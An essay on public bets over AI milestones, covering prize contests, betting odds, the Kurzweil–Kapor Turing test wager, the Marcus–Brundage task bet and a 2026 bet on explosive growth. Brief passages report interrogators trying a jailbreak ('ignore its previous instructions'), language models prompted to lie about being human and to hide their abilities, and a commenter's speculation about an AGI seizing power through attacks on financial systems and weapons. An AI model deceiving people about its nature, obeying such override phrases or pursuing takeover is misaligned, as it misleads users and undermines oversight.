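# Public bets on AI milestones and AI risk as a delayed test of dissenting forecasts

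## How a public bet tests a forecast that cannot yet be checked

A public bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is a wager, on published terms, over whether AI will reach a stated capability or have a stated effect by a given date. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have made such bets, for stakes from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some expect AI to transform the economy within a decade, others do not, and at least one pair has bet on the end of the world. Many of these bettors hold a dissenting forecast, a prediction that differs from what most of their audience believes, and they cannot yet show that they are right.

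Some dissent can be checked immediately. A programmer who reports a security hole to a software company is contradicting the company, but its engineers can reproduce the fault that afternoon and pay the finder that week. Forecasts such as "AI progress will stall" or "AI will kill us by 2030" allow only a delayed test, a check that becomes possible when the predicted date or event arrives. Anyone who wants to reward the forecaster can either award a prize now for arguments that persuade a panel of judges or make a bet that pays out later, depending on what happens.

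### Paying for persuasion

The largest prize of this kind came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the fund's Nick Beckstead published his probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The fund offered money to anyone whose published analysis moved those probabilities far enough in either direction.

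| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |
| Human extinction, or a drastic curtailment of humanity's future, from losing control of AGI (if AGI comes by 2070) | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Smaller awards, down to $15,000, would go to work that informed the fund without changing its views as much. The fund judged entries at its own discretion, with no appeal. Beckstead recognized that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. So the fund added a second jury of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting shorter-term events, who could recommend an award of $200,000 or more for an entrant the fund had wrongly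 passed over for one of the big prizes. These procedures got little use. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely.

Beckstead described the starting probabilities as "fair betting odds", meaning odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides. But the fund was not offering to bet. An essayist who persuaded the fund to lower its probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2% could have collected $1.5 million within months, and kept the money even if AGI arrived in 2030.

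Open Philanthropy (2022), a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller replacement contest, partly so that the work people had already done for the Future Fund would not be wasted. The contest kept two of the questions, AGI by 2043 and catastrophe given AGI by 2070, and offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). A panel screened out bad-faith entries without seeing the writers' names, then judges picked at least 24 finalists and chose the winners from among them. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to considerations that changed their beliefs about the timing or danger of AGI, and one third to clarifying the concepts.

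The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees whose probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, explained that the organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which an outsider could not easily represent. That is a sensible reason for a funder to judge its own contest, but it also means that entrants were writing for the people whose opinions they disputed.

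This contest paid out its full $225,000 in August 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay attacking an evolutionary argument for sudden loss of control. Judging by their titles, most of the other winners also favored less alarm than was common among people worried about AI, so the judges were evidently willing to pay for disagreement. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views. Schukraft added that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. One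 reader of the Open Philanthropy announcement asked whether any entry had changed a panelist's mind, and how. The announcement gives no before-and-after probabilities.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", another essay listed on EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, did not win. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote it, also bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that AGI would not set off explosive growth by 2043, as Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* records. The contest panel judged the essay within months, based on what a few employees found informative. The bet may take until 2043 to settle, but no panel's opinion of the essay will affect the result.

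### The parts of a bet

Suppose Ruth thinks household robots are close and Omar does not. They bet on the claim that, by December 31, 2030, a robot on public sale will be able to clean a stranger's kitchen unaided. Because they could argue for years over "clean" and "unaided", they also need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won. The robot must clean three kitchens, with an hour for each, without anyone touching or steering it and without breaking any dishes. They name a friend they both trust as the judge, who will choose the kitchens and give the verdict. They agree that the loser will pay by bank transfer within 30 days. They also set the stakes, the amount each will lose if wrong. Ruth puts up $100 and Omar puts up $400, so the odds are 4:1.

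If Ruth's probability of winning is *p*, her average gain in dollars is

400*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 100,

which is zero when *p* is 0.2. This 20% is her break-even probability, and in general it equals a bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes, here 100/500. If Ruth believes the chance is 30%, the bet is worth $50 to her on average; if she believes it is 10%, she should expect to lose $50. Omar's break-even probability is 400/500, or 80%, so he gains on average if he thinks the robot has less than a 20% chance of arriving. The calculation leaves out the years of waiting and the risk that the loser will not pay, both of which can matter a good deal.

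A real bet has the same odds with larger stakes. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. That side breaks even if its probability of winning is 60,000/300,000, again 20%. Its members can therefore reasonably take the bet without thinking explosive growth is likely, and a loss in 2033 would not by itself show that they had been unreasonable.

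An onlooker learns more from the outcome of a bet when the bettors' forecasts were further apart. Suppose Ruth gave the robot a 40% chance of arriving and Omar gave it 10%. If it arrives, Ruth will have given that outcome four times the probability Omar did, which is respectable evidence for her view of robotics. If it doesn't, Omar will have given that outcome only 1.5 times the probability Ruth did (90% against 60%). Someone who bets on an unlikely event can therefore gain more credibility by winning than they would lose by losing, at least when the odds accurately reflect how unlikely the event was.

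### Wagers, markets and unpaid forecasts

The growth bet is a private wager whose parties agreed on terms on the social network X over two days in August 2026 and publicly posted a document. The only things that enforce such a bet are the law, where it applies, and the embarrassment of defaulting publicly. A registered wager also has an institution, such as the website Long Bets, that keeps the record.

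In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a claim comes true. If a contract paying $10 on rain next Monday sells for $3.20, the market's rough estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. The price moves as news comes in, and a trader who wants to leave can sell. By contrast, the odds in Ruth and Omar's bet stay fixed once they agree, and neither can withdraw without the other's consent unless the terms allow it.

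People can also record a forecast without betting money on it. The forecasting site Metaculus has a series of questions on the outcomes of bets made by the economist Bryan Caplan, including one on explosive growth from AI, where anyone can record a probability. Forecasters risk only their reputation and don't have to find someone willing to take the other side. A recorded probability is also more exact than a bet, because someone who accepts 4:1 odds could believe the event is 25% or 90% likely.

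### Hanson's market and Caplan's oath

The case for using bets to settle intellectual disputes is much older than the argument about AI. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academics are rewarded "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Grants, publications and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, and a researcher who is proved right after failing to get tenure gains little. Hanson proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions, with judges to settle them where necessary, and used Alfred Wegener as an illustration. Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. With a market, he could have offered a token bet at 1–4 odds, which would have implied at least a 20% chance of vindication. Opponents who called the theory impossible would then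 have had to bet against it or let that figure stand, because ridicule would not have moved the price.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), economists at the Stockholm School of Economics, prompted by Hanson's paper, later tried a version of this by setting up a market on which psychology findings would fail to replicate. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that few traders in such a market will have run an experiment, so they add only opinion. Hanson's 1990 paper had partly answered this with an imaginary laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring the mass of a particle, bets on its own secret result, publishes it and comes away with $400,000. But the example needs a market with a lot of money in it, and a $100 bet between two people would not fund any research.

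Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, extended the idea from institutions to personal conduct. Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012) commits anyone who takes it to respond to a challenge by betting on the statement, refining it, or recanting. Bettors must declare any reservations when they make the bet, and may not claim after losing that they were "really right". In *What's In the Name?*, Caplan (2022) argued that bets turn vague talk into precise statements, reveal how much real disagreement then remains, and over time produce track records by which to judge thinkers. Caplan's own record then stood at 23 wins out of 23.

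Caplan puts most weight on a bettor's overall record. Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* concedes that a single bet usually proves little, and compares a long run of wins to a tennis ranking. But a count of wins means little without the odds. Caplan's *My Complete Bet Inventory* includes some bets at even odds and one that staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president, which has a break-even probability of 99.5%. Someone with no special insight would win 23 fair coin-flip bets in a row about once in eight million tries, but would win 23 bets like the one on Ron Paul about nine times in ten. Caplan's list mixes different odds, so the chance of winning 23 such bets without special insight lies between those figures. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* raises a selection problem with betting in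 general, which is that the public hears about some bets and not others. Publishing a complete inventory is a good remedy, but Caplan had forgotten a couple of his bets and needed a student's help to compile one.

Even a good betting record may not persuade the people it should. Hanson's paper describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of weather cycles, who bet against a bookmaker at the official British forecasters' odds. Over half a year, he made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. The bookmaker was losing money and adjusted the odds, but the official forecasters, who had no losses from the bets, continued to ignore Corbyn.

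The economist Tyler Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would tax ideas. Caplan, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, answered that it taxes thinking out loud only when the speaker refuses to back down under constructive criticism. Hanson likewise wanted to challenge people who insist that they are right, and to leave alone those who only offer an interesting idea. That distinction seems fair, but it does not make every refusal to bet suspicious. A contributor to Econlib objected that people decline bets for reasons other than fear or insincerity, and compared the demand to bet to a playground dare. For those who dislike gambling, The American Prospect's *Pundit Accountability Project* (2009) suggested that a media watch organisation could tally pundits' testable predictions and publish the results later. This would impose much the same accountability, provided that the pundits made testable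 predictions.

### A bet without an argument

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a post on the forum LessWrong that had called for an alarm about imminent AGI. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 2026, or by 2030 at different odds. The person who wrote the post retracted it, praised the offer as a model of constructive dialogue, and took the 2026 bet. Another commenter asked how the offer could be constructive when it "presents no arguments" for its position and so gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

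Barnett replied that they had meant the post "as a bet, and only a bet". Barnett added that writing out a full case can take many hours, and that a norm of requiring one with every bet would discourage people from betting. This is probably right about incentives, but it does not answer the commenter's complaint, because a reader who wants to know today whether AGI is near learns from the offer only that two people were willing to risk up to $1,000.

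Hanson had argued years earlier that a bet gives some information about belief, since people who believe a claim more strongly will, other things equal, stake more on it. In the debate that followed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a critic imagined two engineers proposing a circuit, one who bets that it works and another who supplies a competent analysis. The critic argued that a customer would prefer the analysis, because the bet is unnecessary if the first engineer is known for rarely being wrong and uninformative otherwise. This argument doesn't address how an unknown engineer gains a reputation. Winning bets is one way, though it is slow when each bet takes four or eight years to settle.

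Barnett and Besiroglu's choice of milestones did contain the beginnings of an argument. Two of the seven were a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that could drive 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake. One commenter objected that an AGI might rule every country and still be unable to do either. Another asked how an AGI would take power without physical abilities, and suggested attacks on financial systems, computer networks and weapons as possible means.

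## Deciding the winner by tests and judges

Ruth and Omar can settle their bet about robots in three kitchens. "Human-level AI" is harder to put into rules, because people disagree about what human intelligence is as well as when a machine will have it. Two open bets handle this differently. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, chose one test and wrote a detailed procedure for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks and left most of the procedure to a panel of judges.

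### Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass such a test by the end of 2029. The money will go to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

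Turing left out much of what a referee would need to know, such as how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges should be. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) published rules to fill these gaps. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, hold two of the seats and together choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. If either man is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with whoever best represents the views in the essay he wrote for the bet. The committee then appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.

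Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. Afterwards each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer needs the label "human" from at least two judges. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass this second test, the computer needs a median rank at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

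| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two judges each ranked a real person below the computer, so they may well have labeled it human. But the computer's median rank matches only foil C's, so it fails. The ranking protects Kapor against lenient judges, because a judge who labels all four candidates human must still decide which one seemed least human.

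It also makes the test hard for a perfect imitator to pass. If the judges cannot tell the candidates apart and rank them at random, the computer gets a median rank of 3 or 4 half the time. That is always enough to pass, because at most one foil can do better. A median of 2 is occasionally enough too, so the overall chance of passing is 9/16, or 56%.

Every session must include at least three such trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. The number matters because a perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three only 18% of the time. The wording suggests that one is enough, because a computer counts as passing the Turing test once it passes both the labeling and the ranking. The committee, which writes the detailed procedures, could settle this in advance.

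Kurzweil, another committee member or Long Now can also call a session before 2029, and whoever calls it selects the computer. A committee member who calls an early session must pay for it or raise the money, and Long Now can refuse to run more than two before the final one. Apart from the expense, early sessions can only help Kurzweil, because a pass wins him the bet and a failure doesn't lose it. Two early sessions and a final one would include at least nine trials. If a single pass is enough, a computer with a 20% chance of passing each trial would have an 87% chance of winning him the bet over nine trials.

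The two men can agree to change a rule only if it turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or contrary to Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make such a change. Scholars still argue about what Turing intended, so a committee that appealed to his intent would have to take a side. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the game was an illustrative device within a larger argument, and that the idea of the test as a practical contest became dominant only later, particularly from the early 1990s.

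At least one rule probably needs changing. It requires judges, foils and committee members to be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, and "the use of an external computer" is given as an example of enhancement. Read literally, it would exclude anyone who thinks problems through with a chatbot, perhaps including Kurzweil and Kapor. The rule was presumably meant to stop people from getting help during the test, and the two men could easily agree to say so.

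### Why a pass in San Diego did not end the bet

Language models have already passed shorter Turing tests. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. In each five-minute game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side, then picked the one that seemed human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

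Both language models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. Jones and Bergen then ran fifteen-minute games with another 205 online workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. The result also seems to hold in Finnish, a much smaller language that researchers had expected to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges' final verdicts in a Finnish test were right in 17 of 36 games.

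These games were much easier for the machine than a session under the rules of the bet would be. A typical conversation in the fifteen-minute games had 22 messages. A two-hour interview at the same pace would have about 176, and the judge would not be dividing attention between two conversations. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be more exacting, but their evidence on whether more time helps interrogators is mixed. Interrogators in the five-minute study did better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. Among online workers, LLaMa scored 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the fifteen-minute ones, but with about 150 games in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

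The bet's judges would also be different. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the other party to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. Kapor or his delegate will have a say in choosing the judges, and would presumably want people who know these tricks. But interrogators who knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them, so expertise may help less than Kapor would hope.

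If GPT-4.5's 73% had carried over to two-hour interviews with skilled judges, it would usually have outranked at least two of the three foils. Forecasters seem to expect that some model will reach that standard. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question, their median date for an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test with informed judges was May 2029, only months before Kurzweil's deadline.

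### A model that could pass but never does

A language model might have all the abilities it needs to pass a Turing test and still fail. Jones and Bergen point out that without a prompt, a model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. AI companies commonly train their chatbots to admit this when a user sincerely asks. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". The rules of the bet permit the lying, but a company that doesn't want its products to impersonate people has little reason to build a model that excels at it.

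The computer must also hide abilities that most people lack. In the San Diego study, some interrogators correctly identified a human because the person didn't know something that any AI would know, and this was among the more reliable clues. A judge with two hours could ask for a sonnet in Hungarian and a proof in number theory, and the computer would have to do both badly to seem human. Bergen has concluded that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since machines already answer many questions better than people do. A machine could therefore surpass most people intellectually and still fail the bet's test because it didn't hide its abilities well enough.

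Kurzweil can get around some of this because he can choose the computer for a session he calls, and developers could fine-tune an openly available model to behave like a person without any special prompt. But the strongest models may belong to companies that won't lend them. A computer has to pass in an actual session by the end of 2029, so Kapor wins if the only model capable of passing is never made available for one.

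### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The second bet depends on what AI could do if someone made a reasonable effort. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed in December 2024 that Brundage would win if AI could perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage accepted odds of 10:1 against himself, with the money going to charity. They also agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of the generality in artificial general intelligence.

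Tasks involving novels, code and mathematical proofs had already appeared in a bet that Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) proposed to Elon Musk, along with cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage dropped physical tasks so that the result would not depend on advances in robot hardware. The table lists their ten tasks in shortened form, with a rough assessment of how each stood in late 2026.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
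|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Probably within reach; humor is hard to test |
| 2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| 3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious fabrications | Facts are checkable; quality is partly taste |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve its puzzles | Open |
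| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Probably within reach; depends on the error rate allowed |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language | Met if judges tolerate a few bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | Turns on taste; doubtful |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Turns on taste; doubtful |
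| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Arguable |
| 10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Met in substance; formal test remains |

Marcus and Brundage ask whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, and suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. No one needs to have built the system already, so a screenplay-writing system could count even if no studio wanted to pay for it. Some tailoring to each task is acceptable, since people also need to study screenplays before writing one, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

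Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like, take months to decide, and form their own view of how general the systems are. The published terms name no judges and provide no way to appoint them if the two men disagree. In Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, Long Now can break such a deadlock.

#### Proofs and discoveries

The proof task has already been amended. A published proof usually relies on earlier theorems, some of which may never have been written in computer-checkable form, so an AI might have to formalize thousands of pages of earlier work to formalize a ten-page paper. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it, and Marcus and Brundage's terms now include Litt and Davis's amendment. The AI will get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must succeed on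 all of them. The papers may use only results already in formal libraries or within *N* additional pages of them. The terms leave *N* to be announced, and the judges have the final say.

AI has since done much harder work of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. That is well within the ten person-weeks of labor that Marcus and Brundage allow. Still, 20 out of 20 is a strict standard, since a system that formalized 97% of such papers would have only a 54% chance of formalizing all 20. If one of the papers contained a real mistake, nobody could formalize its proof as written, and the judges would have to decide whether to count that as a failure by the AI.

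The discovery task is harder to assess. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, averaging about three hours of computing per problem, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #189*. The solutions are original work, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery and whether any of these changed a paradigm. Later that month, Zvi reported in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected its model Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and argued that the figure should have been above 95%. The staff know the models well but also have an interest in them, and a discovery would help Brundage only if it arrived in time and with little human involvement.

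#### Code, reading and briefs

AIs now write large programs routinely enough that the dispute is mainly over wording. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* concerns software engineering projects whose results are easy to check. It is often not easy to check a program against a description from someone who can't program, and "bug-free" is an odd standard because large programs by expert humans have bugs too. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a prediction-market question based on the same task, calls the original wording "silly" and "untestable" and replaces it. If the judges tolerate bugs as they would from a good human programmer, this task should count in Brundage's favor.

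The legal task has a similar problem. Anyone can look up a cited case to see if it exists, but the terms don't specify how many briefs the judges must check. An AI that invents one case in every 500 briefs would probably pass if the judges checked 20 and fail if they checked 2,000.

For films, novels and games, the judges will need material the model has not seen, because a model can answer questions about a famous novel from its reviews, or finish a famous game by recalling a walkthrough. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Taylor also graded as correct a forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by then. That forecast was a little easier for Marcus to get right than the bet will be to win, because the bet does not require a single system.

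#### Pulitzers and Oscars

The judges can check much less when the task is a book or screenplay. The bet doesn't require an actual prize, so they will have to imagine what a prize jury might think. Zvi wrote in *AI #190*, an October 2026 issue of his newsletter, that AI writing "still needs work". *Hurtling through 2026* asks for something comparable, a text adventure or visual novel, written from a one-paragraph prompt, that its author considers at least as good as a named favorite. Two AI models the author consulted both answered that nothing had met this standard yet. That test depends on the author's own taste, whereas Marcus and Brundage's judges might admire different films, and could also be harder to please if they knew that a machine had written the script.

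The books, screenplays and discoveries are likely to decide the bet. Even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, Brundage still needs one of these three. If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of getting all of them would be 48%. The real chances are not independent, since a better model tends to be better at most things, but Brundage has very little room for failure. A commenter on the announcement said at the time that the three tasks went well beyond ordinary AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

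In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also favored Marcus, giving him an 83% chance. Most of the evidence above came later, and advances in mathematics and programming since then have improved Brundage's position. Marcus still looks more likely to win, mainly because of the literary tasks and the need for a nearly perfect score on everything else.

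Marcus has not softened his position. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published in February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledged that language models had correctly solved some open mathematical problems, but argued that success on benchmarks did not prove general intelligence. They wanted to see flexible competence in new situations rather than success on "fixed or curated task batteries". In a lecture posted online the next month and covered in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus called large language models "deeply flawed imitators". Brundage had predicted in 2025, in a remark Taylor collected, that something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" would exist by the end of 2027.

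A list of ten tasks is a task battery. Marcus could reply that "almost any new video game" and "arbitrary proofs" are meant to require the flexibility he has in mind. The terms also let the judges consider generality. But he loses the bet if they find that AI can do eight of the tasks, even if he still thinks the systems are imitators.

### Exact rules and trusted judges

With exact criteria, bettors know beforehand what will count, and outsiders can check the result. Checking the ranking in Kurzweil and Kapor's test, for example, only requires finding a median. But a bettor could also win on a technicality. Kurzweil could win because a mediocre computer got lucky in one of nine trials, and Kapor could win because AI companies dislike impersonation. Neither result would be much evidence about whether machines had reached human intelligence, which is what the two men disagree about. Official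 statistics would leave the bettors less to argue over, but none exist for human-level intelligence.

Judges with discretion can ignore accidents like these, forgiving a stray bug or refusing to count a system built around one particular film. But Marcus and Brundage might then argue over who should judge, because a panel of novelists might treat AI-written fiction very differently from a panel of engineers. The amendment on proofs shows how far the terms of a bet can narrow judges' discretion once someone identifies a specific problem, but a similar amendment for "Oscar-caliber" is hard to imagine.

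Bettors can also agree to let one person decide the winner. Taylor records a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and another user of X, which Druggan wins if Litt says on December 31, 2030 that AI has generated interesting mathematical research. They didn't need to define "interesting", and didn't, because they are betting on Litt's opinion. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that in August 2026 Litt conceded a bet of his own on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, which probably improves Druggan's chances.

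## Deciding the winner by economic figures

Instead of relying on a test or a panel, bettors can bet on AI's effects, using figures that a statistical agency or a company's accountants would publish anyway. In February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, challenged the blogger Scott Alexander to bet on whether the economy would stay basically normal for three years. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's explanation that he chose the economy because its indicators are more or less objective, while "fuzzy terms like AGI" let people keep changing the criteria.

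A bet on the economy tests something different from a bet on AI capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that it would require AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on whatever it automated, along with several other conditions. Moll could therefore win a bet against explosive growth even if Brundage comfortably won his bet with Marcus on AI capabilities.

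### The terms of the 2026 growth bet

The bet that Moll and Ho made with MacAskill's side in August 2026 consists of three bets, each at 4:1 odds. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The loser of each bet will pay the winner directly, so nobody has to cover a teammate's debts.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The bet specifies a quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that anyone can look up online.

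The previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter up to one year before the quarter in question. This rule, which Moll posted during the negotiations, is meant to prevent a recovery from a recession from counting as explosive growth. Suppose output per person reaches a record level, set at 100, in the second quarter of 2029, and then a severe recession begins.

| Second quarter of | Output per person | Change from a year earlier | Compared with previous peak |
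|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 100 | | |
| 2030 | 80 | −20% | −20% |
| 2031 | 94 | +17.5% | −6% |
| 2032 | 116 | +23.4% | +16% |

If the terms compared each quarter only with the year before, MacAskill's side would win in 2031. Under the actual terms, it wins in 2032, when output per person is 16% above the old record. The rule also makes it harder for MacAskill's side to win if a real AI boom starts in a recession. In this example, output per person would have to rise by 44% from its low point before the growth counted.

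A clause that MacAskill posted the same day helps his side. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of human beings. Without this clause, counting a few hundred million AI systems as residents could halve output per person just as the economy began to grow rapidly. The clause still allows MacAskill's side to win if a disaster kills a fifth of the population without affecting production, because output per person would rise by 25%.

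The bet settles as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter, roughly a month apart, and often revises them again in later years. If a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will rely on the third estimate. A first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet immediately, and MacAskill's side would keep its winnings even if the BEA later cut the figure to 14%. This gives the fast-growth side a slight advantage, because an estimate that is too high can win it the bet before the last quarter, while one that is too low only delays the result. But errors of this size matter only if growth is close to 15%.

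If the BEA abandons the series, or the result is unclear for some other reason, a neutral arbiter will decide. The terms leave the choice of arbiter for later, so the parties could deadlock over it as Marcus and Brundage did over judges, although they are much less likely to need an arbiter.

The parties will adjust the payments for consumer price inflation. If prices rise by 25% before the bet settles, for example, Moll's $40,000 becomes $50,000, which he would give to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money in escrow.

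Other people may have joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relays an account by Kling in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is on MacAskill's side, and Moll would owe $80,000 or collect $20,000. Those figures would fit a second bet of $10,000 against $40,000 on the same terms. In Kling's account, Hanson is also among those who doubt that growth will reach 15%.

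### Most of the disagreement is below 15%

US growth is far below 15%. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), the series used in the bet, shows growth of 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and between 1.6% and 2.3% in each of the four quarters before that. According to Noahpinion's *Roundup #88*, even China has reached 15% in only one year since its rapid growth began, 1984, when it was very poor. The same post cites a set of forecasts in which AI experts' most optimistic scenario had growth of 5.3%.

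Some serious forecasts go as high as 15%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth rises to 15% a year. Even then MacAskill might not win. If the population grew by 0.5% in the same year, output per person would rise by 14.4%, just below the range in which the bettors would wait for a third estimate.

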